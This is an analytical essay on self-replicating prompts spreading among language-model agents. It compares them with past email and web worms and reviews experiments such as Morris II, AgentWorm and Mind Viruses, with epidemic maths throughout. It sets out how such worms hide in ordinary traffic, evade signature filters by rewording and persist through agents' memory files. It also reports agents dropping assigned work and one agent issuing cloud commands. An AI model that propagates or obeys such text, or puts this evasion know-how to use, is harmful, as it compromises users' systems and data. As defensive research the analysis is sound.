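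Samy released the worm just after midnight on 4 October 2005. Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity* quotes him recalling 200 friend requests after eight hours and, later, a million. After 13 hours he had about 2,500 new friends and 6,400 more requests. Since each infected viewer's browser sent a request, these figures roughly track the outbreak. They imply that the number of infections doubled about every hour, both before and after the eighth hour. At that pace it would have passed a million after about 20 hours. MySpace stopped the worm by shutting down the site.

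Grossman (2007), whose company sold website security, compared first-day totals in *Cross-Site Scripting Worms & Viruses* and concluded that Samy had spread faster than earlier worms, including Code Red (359,000 machines) and Slammer (at most 75,000). The comparison is misleading because Code Red's infections doubled in less than half the time Samy's did, and Slammer infected most of its victims within ten minutes. Samy's total was larger because MySpace had 32 million potential victims, of whom the worm had reached only about 3%.

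MySpace's traffic also suggests that the worm spread mostly through popular profiles. The site had 9.5 billion page views in September, or about 0.4 per user per hour. For the worm to double every hour, each infected profile had to infect about 0.7 new viewers per hour. The average profile got too few views to do that, even if every page view on the site was of a profile.

### What sets the speed

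An email worm's speed depends on how many contacts each victim has, how likely those contacts are to open the message, and how long they take to open it. Multiplying the first two gives the reproduction number. If a victim's mail goes to 50 people and a tenth of them open it, each infection leads to five more, and one case grows to about 100,000 in seven rounds. Melissa could have spread this far between Friday afternoon and Monday with rounds of about ten hours each. The 10% is an assumption, but the calculation shows that a worm can spread widely over a weekend even when people check their mail only a few times a day.

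*Modeling and Simulation Study of the Propagation and Defense of Internet Email* (Zou, Towsley and Gong, 2007) simulated a worm spreading by email among 100,000 users with an average of eight contacts each. Each user checked for mail at intervals and had a fixed probability of opening any infected message, averaging 0.5 across users. Opening one sent copies to all of that user's contacts. The simulation ignored delivery time, which is tiny compared with the time people take to check their mail.

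The worm spread faster when the researchers made the intervals between checks more uneven while keeping the same average. Suppose each infection leads to four others. If every reader takes an hour, the number of new cases multiplies by four each hour. If two of the four readers take ten minutes and the other two take 110, the average is still an hour, but the quick readers alone double the new cases every ten minutes, multiplying them by 64 in an hour. A few agents that answer at once could similarly speed up contagion in a group where most reply much more slowly.

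Receiving repeated copies also made infection more likely. A user who opens one infected message in ten has a 65% chance of opening at least one if ten arrive. Worms that sent a new batch each time a victim opened another copy therefore infected more people than worms that sent only one batch.

The worm could also die at the start if nobody opened any of the first copies. With *m* copies and the same opening probability *p* for everyone, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*m*. Six copies would all go unopened 1.6% of the time if *p* is 0.5, and 53% of the time if *p* is 0.1. In 100 simulated outbreaks with an average *p* of 0.5, the worm never died out.

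### The shape of the contact network

Zou and his co-authors ran the same worm on three networks of equal size: a random network and a small-world network, where everyone had a similar number of contacts, and a third where a few users, the hubs, had far more, up to 1,833. The worm spread much faster on the network with hubs because it reached them early and each then mailed it to many people. It spread slightly slower on the small-world network than on the random one because the small-world network was more clustered, so more of the worm's mail went to people who were already infected.

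Clustering also explains why Zou and colleagues relied on simulation. Epidemic equations for networks with hubs, such as those of Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, assume that infected members are scattered evenly, but in a real outbreak they sit next to one another. Suppose one person infects three neighbours on a grid where everyone has four. Each of these four infected people has four connections, making 16 in total, but six of these lead to someone already infected, so only ten can spread the infection. An equation that counts all 16 overestimates the speed by 60%. In simulations on all three types of network, infection spread more slowly than the equations predicted.

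Hubs also made the worm easier to contain. Immunising the best-connected 5% of users removed more than half of all links in the network with hubs, and the worm slowed sharply. In the other two networks, the same measure removed less than a fifth of the links and had little effect. To break the network into fragments and prevent any large outbreak, defenders would have had to immunise the best-connected 29% of users in the network with hubs and about 68% in the random one.

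How far this applies to real email depends on whether it has such hubs, and the evidence for them was indirect. The researchers found that more than 800,000 Yahoo! mailing lists ranged in size from 4 members to over 100,000, and reasoned that a machine holding a list's address could in effect reach all its members. Another group had studied address books on a university campus and found no such extreme hubs, but address books don't show who belongs to a mailing list. However, many lists let only an administrator post, so they would not carry a worm from an ordinary member. The researchers also could not test their model against real outbreaks, because email worms sent nothing to the unused internet addresses where monitors had counted Code Red infections.

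A map of an agent network would also need to show which agents can read each channel and which can write to it. If a thousand agents read a channel, a worm could spread to them through it only from an agent that is allowed to write there.

### The contagion worm

Melissa and Love Letter were noticeable because they sent mail that their victims had not written. In 2002, Staniford and colleagues described a worm that would spread only through connections that users were already making. It would carry one attack for a popular web server and another for a popular browser. An infected server would infect the browsers of its visitors, and each infected browser would then infect any vulnerable servers its user visited. They called this method contagion. It would be slower than scanning but would show "almost no peculiar communication patterns", because it would only make some ordinary transfers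 slightly larger.

"How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time" (2002) suggested that file-sharing networks such as KaZaA would suit a contagion worm, which spreads within ordinary traffic, better than the web. On the web, the worm would need one flaw in servers and another in browsers. On a file-sharing network, each computer both requests and supplies files, and most run the same program, so one flaw might be enough. The computers also connect to many others and exchange large files, which would hide a few extra kilobytes. Security staff paid these networks little attention, and users swapping pirated music had reason not to report anything odd.

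To estimate the possible reach, the researchers examined traffic at one large university in November 2001, when its 5,800 file-sharing computers exchanged data with about 9 million outside addresses. If an attacker had started by infecting all 5,800, and the same flaw had worked on every machine, ordinary use would have exposed roughly 9 million machines within the month. As with Code Red, the number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of machines. But the estimate leaves out the further infections that the outside machines would have spread.

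Samy worked much like this three years later, though it needed only a flaw in one website. It spread when people visited an infected page, and Grossman points out that infection hardly changed a browser's network behaviour. Its payload revealed it by sending its author a million friend requests.

### Where agents fit

| | Scanning worms | Worms in messages and pages |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Random addresses | The victim's contacts, or whoever visits |
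| Limit on speed | Waiting for replies, or bandwidth | How soon people read the item, and how many open it |
| Does a reader have to act? | No | Yes, by opening a file or viewing a page |
| Visibility | Heavy traffic, much of it to unused addresses | A surge of mail, or almost nothing unusual |

An infection among agents finds its targets the way the second group of worms did. An agent with a search tool may look up new addresses, but it will still write to readers that exist.

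A self-replicating prompt does nothing until an agent reads and follows it, much as Melissa did nothing until somebody opened the document. But no person has to act if the agent works unattended, so by the test that CERT/CC applied in 1999, the prompt would count as a worm, although Melissa did not. It is less clear whether further copies raise the risk as they do in the email model. They would if an agent follows the same text only some of the time, but they would add little if its response is nearly always the same.

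A worm spreading among language-model agents would face the same limits on speed as an email worm, but its actual speed may be closer to a scanning worm's. A person might read a message after several hours, whereas an agent can be set to read each one as it arrives. Delivery time, which could be left out of the model of email worms, might then matter, as would the time a language model takes to write a reply and any cap on its requests. Agents that run once a day would spread the worm no faster than people do.

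How visible a worm is among agents depends on the instructions in its text. If they make an agent write to everyone it knows, the result is a surge of messages like Melissa's, which a limit on outgoing messages would slow. If they only make the agent copy the text into its next reply, the text spreads like the contagion worm. The email assistants that Morris II targeted already answer mail from strangers, so an extra paragraph need not change how many messages they send or to whom. Staniford and his co-authors expected that catching a contagion worm would take a detector tailored closely enough to the file-sharing program to recognise an abnormal request. For agents, the detector would have to find the worm in ordinary prose, where people and agents quote and forward one another's paragraphs all the time.

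## What have experiments with self-replicating prompts found?

In laboratory experiments, researchers have made text copy itself among email assistants, within teams of agents working on one task, and between copies of agent software that thousands of people run. They used different definitions of success, so their success rates are hard to compare.

*Not what you've signed up for* (2023) gave an early demonstration of a single step of replication. A chat assistant with a mock mailbox read a prepared email and addressed a copy of it to each of three contacts, but no second assistant read the copies.

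### Morris II

Some email assistants store past messages and, when the user wants something written, search for the most similar ones and add them to the model's context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built an assistant of this kind and tested a worm they named Morris II on mail from Enron, the failed energy company whose emails became a public dataset. For each of 20 employees they took 50 received and 50 sent messages, 2,000 in all, and added one message containing a self-replicating prompt.

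For the worm to spread when the assistant writes an email, the search has to retrieve the infected message, and the model has to copy the prompt into its output and carry out the payload. Here the payload was to add private information from the victim's other mail.

The researchers had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,000 replies, expand 1,000 drafts and compose 1,000 new emails from a subject line. When the assistant retrieved 20 messages at a time, all three things happened in about 20% of the replies and expanded drafts. The rate was lower for new emails because their subject lines had less in common with the infected message, so the search found it less often.

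Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new assistant about once in every five emails. Their test does not fully support this, because it scored drafts without sending them to other people's assistants. For the worm to spread, the recipient would need a similar assistant that stored the message, and the sender would have to let the draft go out with a list of private details at the end. The researchers acknowledge that a person reading the draft could see the list.

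The search was probably the main obstacle. Even when the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it found the infected message between 19.5% and 77.1% of the time, depending on the harmless text at the start of the message. Results also varied by search model. With 60% of the mailbox retrieved, one model found the message 57% of the time and another 20%.

The researchers tested longer chains without the search. They put the 20 employees in 50 random orders and had the assistant write one email for each person in turn. Each time, they placed the previous person's email in the model's context, so the infected message was always there. They counted an email as a success only if it contained the whole original prompt, character for character, and at least one private item.

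With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the success rate stayed above 90% until the eleventh hop. By the twentieth, it had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many messages the model read at once. With ten messages in context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at around 100%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64% at the twentieth hop.

The 64% is the share of emails at the twentieth hop that still held the exact prompt and some leaked data, or 32 of 50. The test assumed that every search found the message and every user sent the email, so the figure does not measure the worm's chance of reaching a twentieth person. If the losses were spread evenly along the chain, each hop would have succeeded about 98% of the time. The measure is cautious because it counts only exact copies, and a slightly altered prompt might still work.

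The payload was less reliable than the copying. In a version of the test that collected only email addresses, 26% of the addresses the model listed were not in the ten messages it had read. With 100 messages, the share rose to 37%. Gemini often invented an address from a person's name.

Exact copying also made the worm easy to detect. The researchers built a filter that compares each new email with the messages the model has just read. In their main test, the filter caught every infected email and raised a false alarm on about one ordinary email in 66. They did not test it against an attacker trying to evade it.

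*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the conference version of the work, renames the worm RAGworm and reports that each infected assistant compromised 20 others within one to three days. At the earlier rate of one success in five, reaching 20 would take about 100 emails, each to a different person with a suitable assistant. Few people write 33 to 100 such emails a day, so the reported spread must depend on either a busy mailbox or a higher success rate.

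### Prompt Infection

Morris II was designed to spread between different people's assistants, but in *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied agents that work together for one user. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and others planned, summarised, edited and wrote. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The tests of scams, malware and manipulated content used 360 pairs, each made up of a user request and an attack.

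The researchers tested whether copying mattered by comparing a self-replicating prompt with one that asked the first agent to pass on an order once. When every agent could read the whole message history, the self-replicating prompt succeeded 14% more often with GPT-4o and about three times as often with GPT-3.5. When agents saw only part of the history, the one-off order rarely got past the second agent. The self-replicating prompt could travel further, but it succeeded about 20% less often than with a shared history.

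Copying did not always help the attacker. Stealing data required several agents to do different jobs in the right order. When more than three agents shared a history, a one-off instruction worked slightly better for this than a self-copying prompt, probably because having to copy the prompt gave each agent another chance to make a mistake.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs. They infected one agent directly and counted the turns until every agent was infected. For the three largest towns, the paper gives these times as percentages of the number of agents, and they are converted to turns in the table. The last column assumes that each agent has one partner per turn, so the number infected can at most double each turn.

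| Agents | Turns until all infected | Fewest turns possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 | 4 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 5 |
| 30 | 7.0 | 5 |
| 40 | 9.7 | 6 |
| 50 | 10.7 | 6 |

The number of infected agents followed a roughly logistic curve. Random pairing of the agents made this likely, so the result is weak evidence of how an outbreak would grow among agents that mostly write to the same few contacts.

Each agent stored its conversations and recalled three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important the model had rated them. In the runs shown in the table, the infected text also manipulated that rating. When it did not, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero because agents forgot the text faster than they passed it on. This forgetting corresponds to recovery in an epidemic model.

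### AgentWorm

Morris II and Prompt Infection were tested on applications the researchers had built themselves. *AgentWorm*, from March 2026, tested OpenClaw as its developers had released it. Several copies ran on one isolated machine and communicated through a relay rather than the chat services they would normally use.

The experiment tested every combination of five models, three ways of reaching the next agent, and three payloads. Each of the 45 combinations had 50 trials, for a total of 2,250. A trial succeeded if the victim saved the text in its configuration, ran the payload after a restart, and included the text in its answer to a later, routine message. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, and the rate ranged from 40% to 84% across models.

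The worm could make up to three attempts on each victim, each a conversation of up to eight turns. The first attempt succeeded 46% of the time, averaged over the five models. The success rate might have been even lower if the worm had been allowed only one message per victim.

However, the 63% success rate understates how often agents became contagious, because a trial counted as a failure if the payload did not run. In about 73% of trials, the agent passed the text on. Some models refused to run the payload's commands but still spread the text, and *AgentWorm* calls such agents "asymptomatic carriers".

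Success appears to have depended on the payload, although the paper also claims that it did not. In its trials, the three payloads succeeded 69%, 62% and 57% of the time. With 750 trials for each, chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 12 percentage points between the highest and lowest rates.

A separate test followed 90 chains for up to five hops, 30 for each way of reaching the next agent.

| How the text reached the next agent | Success in the 2,250 trials | Average chain length | Success per hop |
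|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a web page | 51% | 4.1 hops | 86% |
| Add-on from a public marketplace | 82% | 4.8 hops | 96% |
| Direct message | 55% | 3.0 hops | 74% |

The first two routes kept the text intact because an infected agent only had to pass on a link or recommend an add-on. With direct messages, a model had to write the text out again at each hop. *AgentWorm* attributes the shorter chains to this rewriting. For example, a coordinator's order turned into a suggestion from a peer.

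The numbers fit that explanation, at least if the chains used Minimax-M2.5, the experiment's default model. With that model, direct messages succeeded in 96% of attempts at a single infection but in only 74% of hops in a chain. Neither of the other routes did worse in chains than in single infections. But Minimax-M2.5 was the most compliant of the five models, so chains of more resistant agents would probably have been shorter.

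The worm could spread more easily in the testbed than it would in a real channel. The researchers infected the first agent themselves and placed the malicious add-ons in advance. In a busy channel, other messages would compete for an agent's attention, and people might notice a request to change the agent's configuration. In *AgentWorm*, the researchers expect real spread to be slower, with fewer successes per hop.

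### Crossing from one framework to another

A worm that infects only OpenClaw agents could not spread to agents that run on other software. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, from May 2026, tested three open-source agent frameworks, which it leaves unnamed while their developers work on fixes. All three let agents save notes and wake on a schedule to check for work. In each framework, one message started a chain of three hops without further human involvement. A fourth three-hop chain crossed between frameworks through a shared messaging channel, without being adapted to each framework.

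The study shows that such a crossing is possible but gives little idea of how often it would succeed. It reports 100% success with both models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not the number of trials. If there were only three, a text that works 70% of the time would succeed in all of them about one time in three. The study also reports, without figures, that optimised wording survived summarising better than ordinary wording. It omits many details to avoid helping attackers, but the number of trials would not have helped them.

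### Ideas that spread by persuasion

In *Mind Viruses* (August 2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues examined a looser kind of copying, in which an agent adopts an idea and persuades others of it in its own words. The ideas ranged from whale welfare to AI supremacy over humans. The researchers used a language model to rewrite each starting text over many rounds, keeping the versions that spread best.

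In one experiment, six agents shared a programming project, and one was instructed at the start to spread an idea. An agent counted as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end. An idea about AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. Harmless ideas spread more widely, and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents abandoned their assigned work to plan software for translating whale calls.

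At first, the infected agent could message all five others. When it could reach only one, the idea rarely spread any further, even though the researchers had selected the text for its ability to spread. Much of the initial spread therefore came from one persistent agent messaging the others directly, more than from agents passing the idea along.

A second experiment tested longer chains of transmission. At each step, two agents exchanged messages and then lost everything except their saved files. Newly infected agents then met others. Some texts kept their message largely intact through ten transmissions. Others changed as they spread. For example, a text about American dominance became one about dependence on a type of computer system.

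Harmful ideas that spread seldom led to serious harm. Of 20 trials of the AI supremacy text with Gemini agents, only one involved an agent sending commands to the cloud service it was running on. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited, partly because a short warning in an agent's instructions almost always stopped the spread. Several of them work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they tested.

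### OpenClaw, Moltbook and the record outside the laboratory

By early 2026, agents were numerous and connected enough that a self-replicating prompt could spread among them. OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's own machine, works with more than 50 messaging platforms and can browse the web, edit files and run commands. It had more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026, according to the project's own usage data. Many of these agents can join group chats, where they read messages from strangers and from other agents.

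Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, it connected tens of thousands of agents at its peak. OpenClaw agents could also use it, so the two populations overlap, and adding their numbers would count some agents twice.

Neither number measures how many agents are vulnerable. An OpenClaw agent that reads only its owner's messages cannot be infected by a stranger's agent, and one that reads Moltbook may ignore what it finds there. *AgentWorm* projects an outbreak across all 40,000 copies by assuming that each has five contacts, but nobody has published data on which agents read messages from which others. The same researchers inspected publicly available OpenClaw configuration files for security settings that users had left off, not for infected agents.

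By early October 2026, no published work had confirmed a self-replicating prompt spreading from agent to agent outside a test. Matsuoka's August review describes Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as one seen on public email systems. The text that Copilot carried between Word documents and the examples that OpenAI found also came from researchers' own tests.

Agents have influenced one another on a large scale in other ways. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined one attack, though no one has shown that a self-copying text recruited them.

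The lack of confirmed cases is limited evidence that none have occurred, because no one is well placed to see one. Researchers could track Code Red by monitoring traffic sent to unused IP addresses, but a self-replicating prompt often travels in private messages that only the two agents' owners and their service providers can inspect. An outbreak that filled Moltbook with copies of one text would be hard to miss, but one that died out after three or four hops in a company's chat channels could easily go unrecorded.

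## What changes when a language model does the copying?

Every copy of Slammer contained the same 376 bytes. An infected machine sent them straight from its memory, and network equipment normally discarded packets that arrived damaged, so later copies worked as well as the first.

A language model can pass on a self-replicating prompt only by writing it out again, one token at a time, and it can get any token wrong. If a model copies each token correctly 99.99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will copy a 200-token prompt perfectly 98% of the time and a 2,000-token prompt perfectly 82% of the time. Although a changed byte often breaks a program, a changed word may make no difference to the next agent, or it may make the prompt weaker or, occasionally, more persuasive.

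### Two chances in every hop

A hop can fail because an agent ignores the text, or because it passes on a version that no longer works. The adoption probability, *p*, is the chance that an agent exposed to the text follows it. The copying fidelity, *q*, is the chance that an agent which follows it passes on a version that still works. If an infected agent exposes *m* others before it recovers, and none of them is infected yet, the average number of new infections is

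*R* = *m p q*.

Here *m* counts only the agents that read the text, rather than all the names in an address book. When the search in the Morris II experiment failed to retrieve the infected message, *m* was lower because the text never reached the model.

For a classic worm, *p* is close to 1 on a vulnerable machine and 0 on any other, and *q* is practically 1. For agents, both depend on the text, the model and the harness. For example, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* reports that agents followed injected text more often when the harness loaded it with the user's request than with the standing instructions.

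*AgentWorm* recorded separately whether a victim saved the text in its configuration and whether it later included the text in a routine reply, so its trials give a rough idea of how likely each step is.

| Model | Saved the text | Passed it on | Share of savers that passed it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 95% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 89% | 97% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 64% | 97% |
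| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 55% | 85% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 63% | 98% |

The models differed much more in whether they adopted the text than in whether they passed it on. The last column is only an upper limit on *q*, because a reply can contain the text without persuading the next agent. The 74% success per hop in the direct-message chains is a better guide to *q*. Minimax-M2.5 saved the text in all of the single-infection trials that used direct messages, so if the chains used the same model, *q* would account for most of the failed hops and be about three quarters.

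Wang and Saxena's threshold of ten readers in effect assumes that *q* is 1. The table uses their injection rates to show the smallest number of readers at which *R* exceeds 1, both for that value of *q* and for lower ones. The last row uses attacks that researchers had tuned to get past defences.

| Injection rate, used as *p* | *q* = 1 | *q* = 0.75 | *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 10.7% | 10 | 13 | 19 |
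| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 29.6% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4, tuned attacks, 63.3% | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Even a fidelity of one half at most doubles the number of readers needed. But the table's numbers are rough, because it combines rates from one setting with fidelities from another.

### A weakening chain in a growing outbreak

A single line of infection survives *n* hops with probability (*pq*)^*n*. At 74% per hop, only 5% of lines last ten hops. But if each infected agent exposes five others, it infects an average of 5 × 0.74 = 3.7 of them (*R* = 3.7), so the infection can spread even though most lines end early. The tenth generation would contain an average of about 480,000 infections if there were enough uninfected agents.

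An outbreak can also die out even when each copy is very likely to succeed. Suppose each agent in a long pipeline hands its work to exactly one other agent, and the infection survives each hop 97.8% of the time. It has a 64% chance of lasting twenty hops, but because *R* is only 0.978, it eventually dies out, after infecting an average of about 45 agents including the first.

The 97.8% is the twentieth root of 64%, the success rate that Cohen and colleagues measured at the twentieth hop of Morris II with Gemini 1.5 Pro. An email counted as a success only if it contained both the prompt and private data. Some chains that succeeded at the twentieth hop may have failed at an earlier one, because an email could have kept the prompt but left out the private data, and the next email could have included some again. At least 64% of chains still had the prompt at the twentieth hop, so copying alone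 succeeded at least 97.8% of the time per hop on average.

The success rate per hop can also change along the chain, which an average doesn't show. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, more than 90% of chains were still intact at about the eleventh hop, which implies at least 99% success per hop. From there to the twentieth hop, the rate per hop was between about 91% and 99%, depending on how many messages the model read at once. An exact copy of the prompt should work as well late in a chain as early on, so changes in the rest of the email had probably made copying harder. The formula (*pq*)^*n* assumes the same success rate at every hop.

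### Does it help to ask again?

If an agent has a 10% chance of following the text each time it reads it (*p* = 0.1), and each reading is an independent trial, the chance that it follows the text at least once in twenty readings is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If one agent in ten always follows the text and the rest never do, twenty readings infect 10% of agents, the same share as one reading. If half of the agents never follow the text and the other half follow it 20% of the time, twenty readings infect 49%.

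The experiments in *AgentWorm* provide a partial test because they allowed up to three attempts per victim. *AgentWorm* reports success rates for the first attempt and for all attempts combined, but success required the victim to save the text, run the payload and pass the text on. The table below estimates how often victims saved the text on the first attempt, assuming that the other two steps succeeded equally often whichever attempt led the victim to save it.

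| Model | Saved at first attempt (estimate) | Saved within three, if independent | Saved within three, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 71% | 98% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 95% | 92% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36% | 73% | 65% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 54% | 90% | 66% |
| GLM-5 | 55% | 91% | 64% |

The assumption that attempts are independent fits the two most compliant models fairly well but fits Nemotron-3-Super and GLM-5 badly. Part of the mismatch comes from averaging over three ways of delivering the text. GLM-5 was infected in 90% of trials with an add-on but only 39% of trials with a link or a direct message, so later attempts to infect it mostly repeated the kind of request it tended to refuse.

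Each attempt was also a whole conversation, and the worm reworded its request each time, so twenty identical messages would probably achieve less. The 88% is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast, at least if the agent's tendency to comply stays the same.

### Drift and selection

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, studied how text changes when language models repeatedly pass it on. Each model in a chain read a text, wrote its own version and sent that to the next. The researchers measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length as it moved down the chain. The texts drifted towards attractors, which are values that a chain tends to approach over many steps, and the pull was stronger for toxicity than for length.

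A model's instructions can affect how well a text survives. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a replication of an earlier telephone experiment in which each of 20 texts passed through 15 copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers ran every text five times, making 100 chains for each set of instructions. The original instructions told the agents to transmit the message "as accurately as possible", while another set told them only to relay it. According to the paper, asking for accuracy may artificially increase how much of the meaning survives.

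Morris II spreads through a self-replicating prompt, which contains an instruction to copy it. Its high copying fidelity is therefore a poor guide to texts that spread by persuasion, because agents put those into their own words.

Drift could help a text if some altered versions spread better than the original. In an outbreak, those versions would leave more successors, so selection would favour them, provided that the agents they infect pass on the improvement. The telephone experiments cannot show this effect because each text in a chain has exactly one successor, however good it is at getting copied.

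Selection also takes time. Suppose the original text has an *R* of 2, and one copy in a thousand is a variant with an *R* of 2.4. The variant gains 20% on the original in each generation. The original takes about 15 generations to grow from one agent to 40,000, and by then the variant makes up only about 1.5% of copies. The variant would need 38 generations to catch up with the original. A variant with an *R* of 6 would need between six and seven generations.

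A modest improvement is therefore unlikely to take over during one fast outbreak. It would have a better chance if an infection stayed in a population for months, with agents recovering and catching it again.

So far, researchers have done the selecting themselves, as in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments and in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*. In the latter, heavy compression still changed the exact wording of the optimised texts. These results show that some versions spread better than others, but not that a better version would emerge and take over by itself.

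### The error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen calculated how accurately a molecule must copy itself for natural selection to preserve its sequence. Suppose the original leaves σ times as many copies as its altered versions, and a fraction *Q* of its copies are exact. If altered versions never change back, the original keeps its place in the population only if

σ*Q* > 1.

The error threshold is the rate of copying errors above which a text's variants displace it, even if the original has an advantage in spreading. At Morris II's copying fidelity of 97.8%, the original needs an advantage of just over 2% to persist. At 74% fidelity, it needs 35%. Longer texts offer more chances for error, so they need a larger advantage or more accurate copying. If a model gets one token in 10,000 wrong, an original with a 10% advantage can persist only if it is shorter than about 950 tokens.

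The error threshold is different from the epidemic threshold. When *R* is above 1, infection of some kind grows, but the original wording may still disappear among its variants. Agents could then keep infecting one another with texts that barely resemble the one that started the outbreak.

Eigen's result is useful in studying agents mainly as a warning that long, intricate texts are fragile when copied. His calculation concerns exact sequences, but a prompt can be reworded and still have the same effect. The calculation also leaves out repairs, and a language model may correct a garbled sentence because it tends to produce fluent text. The threshold describes a population after many generations, and a fast outbreak may never go through that many. Applying the threshold to agents would require measuring how often a prompt's effect survives copying and how much better the original spreads than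 its variants. Nobody seems to have measured both for the same text.

### Texts that only point to something

Drift in the copied text matters much less if the contagious text is only an instruction to read a particular web page or install a particular add-on. The model then has to copy only an address or a name, and the next agent fetches the rest from the original source. The Morris worm worked similarly, sending a small program that fetched the rest of the worm.

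This explains why chains in *AgentWorm* lasted longer with links and add-ons, which the paper describes as preserving the text almost perfectly over any number of hops. An agent still has to decide to open the page or install the add-on, so pointing to a source raises *q* without necessarily raising *p*. Minimax-M2.5 saved the text in 89% of trials with a link, compared with 100% with a direct message.

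Experiments in which text degrades as it passes from agent to agent are weak evidence that contagion among agents limits itself, because an attacker can largely get exact copies by having each agent fetch the text from the same web page or add-on. Further infections then stop when someone removes that source. The Morris worm didn't depend on a single source, since each victim fetched the worm from the machine that had attacked it.

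Copies of the Sobig.F email worm of 2003 were due to download a further program from about twenty computers, but investigators had almost all of those machines taken offline before the scheduled time. The worm kept spreading by email because it carried its own copying code. An agent worm that keeps its copying instructions on a web page would lose them if that page were taken down.

### Infected to what degree?

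A language-model agent can save a text without acting on it, pass it on without saving it, or follow all of its instructions, whereas the simplest models of Code Red treat a server as either infected or not. In the *AgentWorm* trials, Kimi-K2.5 saved the text 65% of the time, passed it on 55% of the time, and ran the payload 48% of the time. An agent could even spread a dangerous text by quoting it in full in a warning to others.

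The estimate of *R* depends on what counts as infection. *AgentWorm* multiplies five contacts by the overall success rate, which for Kimi-K2.5 gives 5 × 0.40 = 2. Using the share of agents that passed the text on, whether or not they ran the payload, gives 5 × 0.55 = 2.75. Both figures may be too high for direct messages, since neither accounts for versions of the text that stop working later in the chain.

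Agents that do no harm themselves can keep an outbreak going. Matsuoka gives an example with invented numbers and two groups of agents, one well connected and the other more isolated. Each infected agent in the connected group infects an average of 0.75 connected agents and 0.40 isolated ones. Each infected agent in the isolated group infects an average of 0.55 connected agents and 0.45 isolated ones. The infection would die out within either group alone, but transmission between the groups allows it to persist.

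The two groups together sustain the spread. Each isolated case eventually leads to an average of 0.55/(1 − 0.45) = 1 connected case, counting those that arise through other isolated agents. A connected agent therefore leads to 0.75 connected cases directly and 0.40 through isolated agents, for a total of 1.15. Checking only the agents with dangerous permissions could miss this loop.

Even before language models, a machine could carry a worm that it could not run. For example, a file server could store a copy of Nimda in a shared folder, where other machines might pick it up. The server did not send the worm to anyone, but an agent that ignores the payload may still recommend the text to its contacts.

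### Infections that come back from memory

Clearing an agent's context removes a worm's text from what the model reads, but not from files where the agent has saved it. If the harness later loads one of those files, the agent is infected again without any new message from outside. In all 90 trials with *AgentWorm*, the text was still in the victim's configuration after five restarts. Agents ran the payload again after 78% to 90% of restarts on average, depending on how the text had arrived.

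Saving a text and spreading it can happen separately. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, when the researchers stopped agents from writing files, the text could still spread but did not persist. Disabling messaging prevented the text from spreading, though agents still kept it.

Memory can push an infection over the epidemic threshold. Suppose an infected agent infects an average of 0.3 others per session, and the infecting text returns in the next session with probability *r*. The infection then lasts an average of 1/(1 − *r*) sessions. If clearing the context always removes the text, *R* is 0.3 and the outbreak dies out. If the text returns nine times in ten, the infection lasts an average of ten sessions and *R* is 3, provided the agent meets new contacts in each session.

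Forgetting helps an agent recover, as it did in Lee and Tiwari's simulated town. An agent's recovery rate therefore depends on what its software saves and when the software rereads it, so two agents that use the same model may recover at different rates.

Someone could clean a virus off a PC and infect it again weeks later by using an old infected diskette. Code Red also returned to machines after a restart, but it came from other infected machines on the network. Agents can face both problems, since infectious text may return from their own files or from a contact.

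### Rewording and signatures

Antivirus programs have traditionally looked for signatures, which are fixed patterns from known malicious code. A language model can remove such a pattern when it rewords a contagious text, even if no one planned this. *AgentWorm* notes that such rewording made its direct messages harder to detect by exact string matching.

Virus writers varied their code long before language models could do it. Mark Washburn's 1260, from 1990, encrypted each copy differently and varied its decryption routine. Antivirus companies responded by running suspicious programs in a simulated computer until the hidden code became visible. Simile, a virus from 2002, rewrote its whole body, so decrypting different copies revealed different code.

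Those viruses varied their form according to rules written to preserve what the code did. A model follows no such rules when it paraphrases, and it may drop the sentence that makes the next agent copy the text. Rewording therefore hides a contagious text from signature-based detection but makes its copies less faithful. A text that relies on a web address avoids most of this loss of fidelity, but every copy then contains an address that a filter can recognise.

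### Texts that seem worth passing on

An agent that correctly separates instructions from data may still forward a text because the content seems useful or convincing. This could explain some of the spread of harmless ideas that Papadopoulos and colleagues saw between agents. In such cases *p* measures how persuasive the text is to that agent, and a filter that looks for hidden instructions may find none.

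Wang and Saxena describe a related process in which uncompromised agents spread harm by reacting to what others have done. In their simulated market, some language models sold shares because the price was falling, which lowered it further. With 400 such agents, an external shock caused a fall of 17.3%, compared with 9.2% without them. The agents passed no text to each other, and each was responding to a real price.

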